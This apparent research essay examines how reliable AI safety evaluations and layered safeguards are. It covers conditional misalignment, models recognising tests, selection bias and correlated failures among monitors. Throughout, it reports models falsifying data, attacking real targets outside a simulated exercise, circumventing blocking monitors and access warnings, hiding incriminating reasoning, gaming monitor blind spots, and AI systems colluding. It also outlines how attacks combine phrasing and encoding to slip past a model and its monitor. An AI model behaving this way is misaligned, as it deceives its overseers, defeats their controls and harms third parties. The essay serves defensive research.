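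Doctors may since have applied the result too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to a related drug and to other heart conditions without relevant data. Most patients in the trial had recently had a heart attack, and few had received treatment to restore blood flow. A surrogate can fail in one group of patients and still be useful in another.

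### What a valid surrogate requires

It is not enough for a surrogate to predict the outcome. Extra beats were a sign of danger, but removing a sign of danger does not always remove the danger. A simple model separates the two ways in which a treatment can affect the outcome:

total effect on the outcome = *ab* + *c*.

Here *a* is how much the treatment changes the surrogate, *b* is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the surrogate, and *c* is the treatment's effect on the outcome by every other route. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if *b* is reliably different from zero and *c* is negligible or known. In the heart trial, *a* was large, but the total effect was almost five extra deaths per 100 patients. Either suppressing the beats did little good or the drugs did enough harm in some other way to outweigh it.

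Ranking two treatments by their surrogate scores also requires *b* and *c* to be about the same for both. Medical researchers can check this by collecting trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, then seeing whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. An AI lab cannot do this for catastrophes, but it could for lesser harms. For example, it could check whether the techniques that most reduced unauthorised actions on a benchmark also most reduced the unauthorised actions that monitors found in everyday internal use.

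### Conditional misalignment

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) shows how a benchmark score can mislead. It studies three fixes for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

Most of the experiments used coding examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. A model trained only on these also lies and gives dangerous advice about unrelated subjects. The standard test asks eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and the researchers collected 100 answers to each for an AI judge to score. They then asked the same questions with a cue, usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The cue resembled the training data but did not ask for anything harmful.

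| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless chat mixed in, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Harmless chat mixed in, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Harmless chat mixed in, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Harmless chat mixed in, 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
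| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Inoculation prompting, trained on another model's answers | GPT-4.1 | Little or none | 21.6% |
| Inoculation prompting, trained on its own answers | GPT-4.1 | Little or none | 11.6% |

The inoculation rows come from a different dataset, of deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, and the cue there was the inoculation prompt itself.

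Mixing produced the most misleading results, because a model trained on data that was 90% insecure code could still look almost perfectly behaved. The cue for misaligned answers could also be an ordinary topic of conversation. In one test, GPT-4o was trained on data in which 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

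Later training on harmless examples came closest to working. With the cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about ten times as often as on the standard test, though still only once in 250 answers. Two of the eight questions produced most of the remaining misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers on the standard test but a substantial number with the cue.

Inoculation prompting could make a model behave worse than one with no fix at all. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, hidden among about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those 90 examples. Inoculation cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when the test included the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate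 in inoculated models was close to 100%. The same prompt reduced the rate to zero in models trained without inoculation. Even telling inoculated models never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back.

The fixes still did some good. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code had given misaligned answers to ordinary prompts about 20% of the time, and to prompts that evoked coding 65% of the time. The prompts in the new tests were not identical, but a rate of 22% to 25% with a cue is probably a real improvement on 65%. Two changes to inoculation also helped. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved the rate, and including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data cut its rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

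These were small experiments in which models learned by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it worked better there partly because Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and reasoned in writing. However, Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt, which was the strongest cue in the newer study. Anthropic also found that safety training on chats could remove bad behaviour from chat tests but leave up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent. Conditional misalignment is therefore a realistic concern for frontier labs, though its extent in a frontier model is unknown.

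### How a cue can reverse a ranking

Suppose that a share *q* of a model's real use contains a cue. If a model misbehaves at rate *u* without the cue and at rate *v* with it, its overall rate is

(1 − *q*)*u* + *qv*.

Technique A brings *u* down to 0% but leaves *v* at 20%. Technique B leaves *u* at 1% and *v* at 2%. A standard test with no cue favors A, 0% to 1%. In use, A's overall rate is 20% times *q*, while B's is 1% plus 1% times *q*, so B is better whenever *q* is above one in 19, or about 5%. If the cue is computer code, nearly every session with a coding assistant would contain it.

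Failures may also do more harm where the cue appears. A coding agent with access to company servers can do more damage than a chatbot discussing dinner parties, so a lab should weight each kind of use by how much harm a failure would cause. This weighting could favour B even if the cue were rare.

The Dubiński experiments contain a milder case, which shows that techniques with nearly equal results on a standard test can still differ greatly. On that test, GPT-4o's rate was near 0% after either mixing or later training. With the cue, it was above 20% after mixing and below 1% after later training. The experiments used different amounts of harmless data, so they do not establish that later training is better in general.

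### When a model recognises a test

A test can itself act as a cue for a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being watched.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed the models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Because the researchers asked directly, these scores are an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted. The score also doesn't measure whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

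More recently, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (3 December 2026) reported OpenAI's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

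In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognized tests and the time available was short. If Astra never falsified data in the 50.6% of samples where it mentioned a test and behaved normally in the rest, its true falsification rate would be about 0.34%, still far below 36%. For test recognition to explain the improvement, Astra would have to recognize tests much more often than it mentions them in its written reasoning.

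A technique might pass its tests because the model has learned to hide its bad behavior. After evaluating Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI later found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

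OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, using an AI simulation of the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reasonable evidence that stated recognition of tests doesn't explain the improvement, but it can't rule out that Astra recognised tests without saying so.

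Other research suggests that models often behave much the same when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which the rate of complying with requests changed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models, and another in which openly mentioning a test had a limited effect on behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the test.

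Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI placed Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples, for example by contributing malicious code to a public software project. When the instructions forbade internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked because it believed nothing real was at stake, but AISI could not yet tell. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly declared parts of a real environment to be simulated before acting, so a model that attacks only when it believes the targets are simulated could still do real harm.

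### Picking the best of many scores

A lab that tries many techniques and keeps the one with the highest score will usually overrate it, even if every test is valid. Each score is the technique's true performance plus some random error, and the highest score tends to belong to a technique whose error raised its score.

If *n* techniques are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected excess of the top score depends only on *n*:

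| Techniques tried | Expected excess of the top score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Suppose each of 150 techniques really removes half of some bad behaviour, and each measurement has a standard error of four percentage points. The best-scoring technique will appear to remove about 60%, which is 2.6 standard errors above the average. That result would look convincing if only one technique had been tested, but with 150 it is what chance alone would produce.

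Real techniques differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. If their true performance varies as much as the random error does, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. Techniques that borrow from one another also tend to have correlated errors, which reduces the bias further. The bias in the automated-researcher study, where each of the best methods was chosen from roughly 150 candidates, could therefore be well below 2.6 standard errors.

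A fresh test corrects the bias because its errors didn't influence which technique the lab chose. In the example, a new measurement of the winning technique would average 50%, with the usual standard error of four points. The lab should report only this second score. If it retests the top ten and again reports the highest result, it introduces a new bias of up to about 1.5 standard errors.

The second test also has to repeat the step that produced the error. New questions correct for luck in the choice of questions, but if the winning model came from an unusually good training run, it will do well on them too. To correct for luck in training, the lab must train the model again.

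Li and colleagues used a held-out test when looking for questions that reveal whether a model can recognise tests. For each model, they searched a list of 20 questions for the best combination of up to five. There are 21,699 possible combinations, so some were bound to look good by luck. They chose the best combination using a fifth of the transcripts and checked it on the rest. For three of the four models checked, it did better than a standard set of questions from earlier research. For GPT-5.4, the search brought little or no gain.

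A held-out test corrects only for chance. A conditionally misaligned model will pass again if the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones and also lack the cue that triggers its misbehaviour.

### Making surrogates more trustworthy

#### Varied contexts

The obvious response to conditional misalignment is to test each technique in many settings, including some that resemble the training data. A lab can do this better than outside testers because it knows what data it used. It can ask unrelated questions in the format of its coding tasks, or test an inoculated model with the inoculation prompt, its paraphrases and its opposite. It should do the same for every technique it compares, since using cues from only one technique's training data would put that technique at a disadvantage.

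A lab can't test every possible cue because there are far too many. In the Hitler experiment, some prompts triggered the behaviour even though they shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt. A lab may also be unaware that its data contains bad examples. Testing varied contexts makes finding a cue more likely, but a clean result applies only to the contexts the lab tried.

#### Realistic tests and real incidents

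Tests drawn from real use are harder for a model to recognise. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, an AI judge asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated workplace whose transcripts models could not reliably distinguish from real ones. The task itself can still reveal that it is a test. Even in this setting, the AI Security Institute found that models, when asked, could reliably tell its alignment tests from harmless everyday work. Replayed traffic, meanwhile, contains few of the rare situations that worry labs most.

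Researchers can also build tests from past failures. The AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Incidents like these led the institute to build the simulated exercise described above. OpenAI built a similar test after the breach of Hugging Face. It took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack.

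The two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden systems in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in the simulated exercise. Both tests were run without the public version's safeguards, so those safeguards cannot explain the difference. A real incident shows that a danger is genuine, but a test built from it may measure something narrow. A lab that ran only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted which model would attack more often in the other.

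#### Outcomes nobody optimised

A score becomes less informative once people try to raise it, because they may find ways to do so without improving anything else. OpenAI therefore built some of its tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model received a warning such as "access denied", and Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Training could not have targeted these tests, so they are better evidence that good behaviour generalised than a benchmark OpenAI had used throughout training.

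A test is fresh only until the lab changes its training in response to the result. Such changes create the same selection pressure as the repeated audits in Anthropic's bumpers approach. A lab would need a steady supply of new tests, ideally written by people who don't train the model and who keep some of them secret. Even then, a new test may be so similar to the old ones that a model with the same narrow improvement passes it.

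The measure hardest to corrupt is the harm that occurs in use, which is how the heart trial showed that the drugs were dangerous. But 89 patients died before the final count. A lab can measure outcomes this way only for failures it can tolerate, such as a blocked command or a deleted test file.

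## How much do several layers help when their failures are correlated?

Any one technique can pass its tests and still fail, so labs use several layers. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, compared them to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are its weaknesses, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason stressed that the holes open, close and move as people make mistakes and conditions change. A distant decision, such as a cut to the staff training budget, can also open holes in several slices at once.

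How much an extra layer helps depends on how often it fails on the same cases as the other layers. Suppose a lab has two layers, each of which fails on 10% of dangerous cases, and harm occurs only if both fail on the same case. If their failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails, both fail in 10% × 10% = 1% of dangerous cases. If both layers fail on the same cases, both fail in 10% of them, and the second layer prevents no additional harm.

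### From independence to correlation

Most real pairs of layers probably fall between these extremes. If each layer fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The correlation is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the layers always fail together. A modest correlation does far more damage to reliable layers than to unreliable ones:

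| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 101 in a million |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 301 in a million |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 in a million |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the weaker pair's joint failure rate but multiplies the stronger pair's by about 100. When failures are rare, *p*² is much smaller than ρ*p*, so the joint rate is close to ρ*p* and almost all the remaining risk comes from the correlation.

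Testing each layer separately lets the lab estimate *p* but not ρ. To confirm directly that two layers fail together less than once in a million cases, the lab would need about three million representative trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

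### Cases that are hard for everyone

Much of the theory comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working separately is not enough to make the teams' mistakes unrelated.

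In their model, each case *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The teams do not influence one another, so two programs both fail on that case with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the cases that arise in use gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The term (average of θ)² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some cases are harder than others, so even two programs written in complete isolation will then fail together more often than this.

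Suppose that 10% of cases are hard, and that each layer fails on 82% of the hard cases and 2% of the rest. Each layer then fails on 10% of cases, since 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1. But two layers both fail on 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8% of cases, a correlation of 0.64. When one layer fails, the case is probably hard, so the other layer is likely to fail too.

More layers of the same kind help slowly:

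| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% |

The effect can be even larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which all failures occur within the same 1% of cases. One program fails in 0.58% of all cases. If their failures were independent, two such programs would fail together in about 0.003% of cases. In the example they fail together in 0.37%, so the second program prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

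Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a voting system would need to fail less than once in a billion cases, if each version failed twice in 10,000. It would need five if the versions failed independently, but 17 with the spread of difficulty they assumed across cases. They had no data on real difficulty and chose the spread by judgement, so the exact figure matters less than how far off an assumption of independence could be.

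Majority voting can even make failures more likely. If 60% of programs fail on some type of case, a majority of three fails on it about 65% of the time, and larger groups fail even more often. Adding layers can't increase missed harms if any single layer can stop the harm, because all of them must then fail, which three do about 22% of the time. But letting any layer block an action causes more false alarms. Three monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions would together flag up to 3%. A lab can avoid most of those false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree before it blocks an action, but a harmful action then gets through if only one monitor flags it.

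### Layers that differ by design

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, all the teams find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> or θ<sub>B</sub>, and

P(both fail) = (average of θ<sub>A</sub>)(average of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>.

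The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same cases and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose two types of case are equally common. Method A fails on 18% of the first type and 2% of the second, and method B does the reverse. Each method fails on 10% of cases overall, but both fail on only 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36% of cases, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

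Littlewood and Miller also studied how to divide several layers among a few methods when any one layer can prevent the failure. If the methods are equally good and all else is equal, it is best to spread the layers as evenly as possible. With five layers and three methods, a lab should split them two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

Knowing that two real methods have negative covariance is much harder. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation in one experiment, but it involved deliberately planted errors, and they call it rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. It is safer to conclude that two different methods should usually fail together less often than two equally reliable copies of one method, because the cases that are hard for one method are unlikely to be exactly the same as those that are hard for the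 other.

Improving each layer can also make the layers less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. For example, if a lab tunes two monitors on the same set of known attacks, both may improve, but attacks missing from the set may still get past both.

### The beta factor

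Nuclear engineers often use a simpler model for backup equipment. A plant may have two emergency pumps so that one can replace the other, but a flood could disable both. The beta factor, β, is the share of each component's failures that come from such a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Adding the chance that both fail separately gives approximately

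P(both fail) = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

If two layers each fail 10% of the time and β is 0.3, both fail in about 3.5% of cases (3% + 0.49%). A third layer in the same group reduces this only to about 3.03%, and no number of further layers can bring it below 3%. In the Eckhardt–Lee example, by contrast, extra layers keep helping because each one has some chance of stopping even a hard case.

The beta factor suits failures of shared equipment better than errors of judgement. If two monitors read the same activity log and the log stops recording, neither can detect anything, however different their methods are. Giving one monitor a separate log would then help more than adding a third monitor that reads the same log. The beta factor overestimates how often all the layers fail together if a shared cause usually disables only some of them. Nuclear engineers have more detailed models that estimate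 how often a shared cause disables two, three or more layers.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another.

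Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The result was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

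Some students had made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle the points form can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students checked for only one of the two. This mistake caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37, all of which were among the 231. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom cannot explain them.

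Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 0.004%, which is about 17 times less often. Judging by the programs' individual failure rates, the improvement would have been around 650 times if their failures had been independent.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

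The critics argued that the experiment had tested careless programming instead of the proper N-version method. They considered the task too small, the programmers too casual and 200 tests far too few. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, developers had found 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own work. Their programs also had lower failure rates than the programs in the earlier UCLA experiments that published failure rates. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published the failure data needed to test it. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's 64-page specification had dictated many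 of the algorithms, which left its programmers little room to differ.

A separate NASA experiment with 20 programs strengthened Knight and Leveson's case. It used a development method close to the one UCLA preferred and also found that failures were not independent. The critics were right that a few hundred lines of student code differ from an aircraft's control system, but Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion to the program they studied. They objected that engineers were calculating reliability from an unverified assumption of independence, and never claimed that redundancy was useless.

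### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for a program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

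More than half of the programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than in 1986, but one very poor program distorts the comparison. It failed so often (10,469 times) that chance overlaps with its failures account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences.

Many of the other failures came from the same geometric error. The specification asked whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

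Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The averages overstate the benefit for a typical program, because one poor program contributed more than half of all the failures and voting easily overruled it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, so voting was much better at removing errors peculiar to one program than errors that several programs shared.

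Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models, several of them small or already old, and discarded any that failed three basic tests. They then measured how much of the improvement expected under independence majority voting actually delivered:

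| Programs voting | Share of the expected gain, all combinations | Share of the expected gain, all from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 44% | 24% |

Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. As the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts, failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for safety, where unusual cases tend to matter most.

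These experiments concern programs rather than safeguards, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a model that writes code and another that checks it for security flaws. If the models learned from similar data, the checker may miss the flaws that the writer tends to produce. Models from different companies can still share much of their training data, so coming from different companies is only weak evidence that their failures are independent.

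Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. If a checker misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the unrelated ones, the ratio is 3, and the writer's flaws escape three times as often as they would if the two failed independently. Ghanem calls the idea that AI writers, defenders and testers share blind spots a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured all three roles together.

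### When the better layer is the worse addition

If two layers have different failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint failure rate is

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose a lab has a layer that fails 10% of the time and can add only one more. One candidate fails 5% of the time, but its failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing layer's. The other fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing layer.

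With the 5% candidate, both layers fail in 0.5% + 3.3% = 3.8% of cases. With the 20% candidate, both fail in 10% × 20% = 2%. The 5% candidate therefore leaves almost twice as much harm, even though it fails only a quarter as often on its own. It would be the better addition only if the correlation between its failures and the existing layer's were below about 0.23.

The lab needs the new layer only for the cases the existing one misses. The 5% candidate fails on 38% of those cases and the 20% candidate on 20%. A benchmark that scores each candidate over all cases would therefore rank them in the wrong order for this lab, even if its measurements were perfect. A lab that had no existing layer, or wanted to replace the one it had, should still choose the 5% candidate.

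A layer's own failure rate matters as well as its correlation with other layers. An independent layer that failed 60% of the time would leave a joint failure rate of 6%, higher than with either candidate. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in software, two individually inferior methods can make the best pair, but a method can also be too unreliable for its diversity to compensate. In the experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from a single model solved 94% of problems, compared with 91% for mixed groups, even though the single-model groups gained less from voting. This is probably because stronger models had more programs pass the entry tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

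### An adversary who looks for the shared gap

All these formulas average over the cases that arise in ordinary use. Someone trying to jailbreak a model can choose which cases to present, and a misaligned model trying to evade its monitors might do the same. In the earlier example with hard cases, both layers fail in 6.8% of all cases but in 67% of the hard ones, so an attacker who has learned to recognise hard cases will get through on about two attempts out of three.

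An attacker can also combine weaknesses in one message. For example, a certain phrasing may get a model to help with a forbidden task, and an unusual encoding may hide the answer from a monitor. The layers' failures look independent in ordinary traffic because the phrasing and the encoding almost never appear together there. Ghanem adds that an attack developed against one model often works on others with a similar structure, which makes layers built from the same model family an easier target.

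Studying correlated failures is useful even when the adversary is intelligent, though some critics conclude it is pointless. An attacker still needs a way past every layer, which is harder to find when the layers have less in common. But the critics are right that an average correlation measured on ordinary cases understates the danger, because a low figure shows only that the layers seldom fail together when nobody is trying to make them fail.

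The usual reply is that the adversary may not know every layer, and may set off an alarm while looking for gaps. Suppose each attempt gets past all the layers with probability *s*, and each failed attempt leads the lab to shut the attacker out with probability *d*. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*].

If *s* is 1% and the lab never shuts anyone out, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If the lab has a 10% chance of shutting the attacker out after each failed attempt, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. If the lab has a 50% chance, it falls to about 2%. Detecting and responding to failed attacks can therefore matter as much as the layers' failure rates.

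This protection is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere, for example on an openly available model similar to the lab's monitor, because the attacker would then arrive with a much higher *s*. Layers are also difficult to keep secret when labs publish descriptions of their safeguards, and a model may find weaknesses without a description. In the reward-hacking experiments by Wong and colleagues, models learned to exploit a monitor's blind spots through trial and error during training. A lab should therefore measure how often its layers fail together, first in ordinary use and then against skilled attackers who know about every layer.

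## Which current techniques fail together or undo each other?

A lab can apply the formulas for joint failure only if it knows how often its own techniques fail on the same cases, which hardly anyone has measured. The broadest comparison is theoretical. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven techniques fail.

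### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Labs already train their models on human and AI feedback, which are two of the seven techniques. The other five are less familiar:

- Weak-to-strong training uses the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a human judge picks the winner.
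- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems. Developers train a stronger system on the combined result and then repeat the process.

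A failure mode is a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. Dung and Mai consider these:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to bear what the technique costs them.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves so suddenly that the technique stops working.
- Early deception: a model learns early in its development to pretend to share human goals.
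- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: the technique does not stop bad behaviour from spreading after narrow training.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: the model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

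| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
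| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share six failure modes, and human feedback shares five with each of them. All three fit the way labs already train models, which makes them cheap but also gives them many of the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want labs to work out how to add debate to current training, and they suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI, which companies would probably find too expensive. They also call for more research on dangerous generalisation because it affects every technique except Scientist AI.

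### How much weight can the table bear?

Dung and Mai's table and written analysis conflict on iterated amplification. In the text, they warn that AI systems working on different subtasks may deceive people or collude, but in the table they mark the technique as safe from both. The mismatch remains in the version they published in July 2026. It affects their conclusion because they call iterated amplification promising partly for having so few failure modes. It has two in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four in the text.

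The case for debate is also weaker than it looks. According to the table, representation engineering shares only two failure modes with human feedback, which labs already use. Replacing human feedback with debate removes only one of them, early deception. Debate's "no" for early deception relies on mathematical results in which honest debaters win under idealised conditions. That "no" presumably would not hold if the debaters colluded, and the table lists collusion as one of debate's weaknesses.

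Counting shared failure modes ignores how likely each one is. Suppose techniques A and B share six conditions, each with a 1% chance of arising, while C and D share one condition with a 30% chance. A and B look much worse in a table, but they face a shared condition at most 6% of the time, compared with 30% for C and D. A shared condition doesn't guarantee joint failure either, since a "non-negligible" chance of failing could be 5% or 95%. The safety tax is a different kind of problem because it makes a lab less likely to adopt a technique but doesn't stop the technique from working once adopted.

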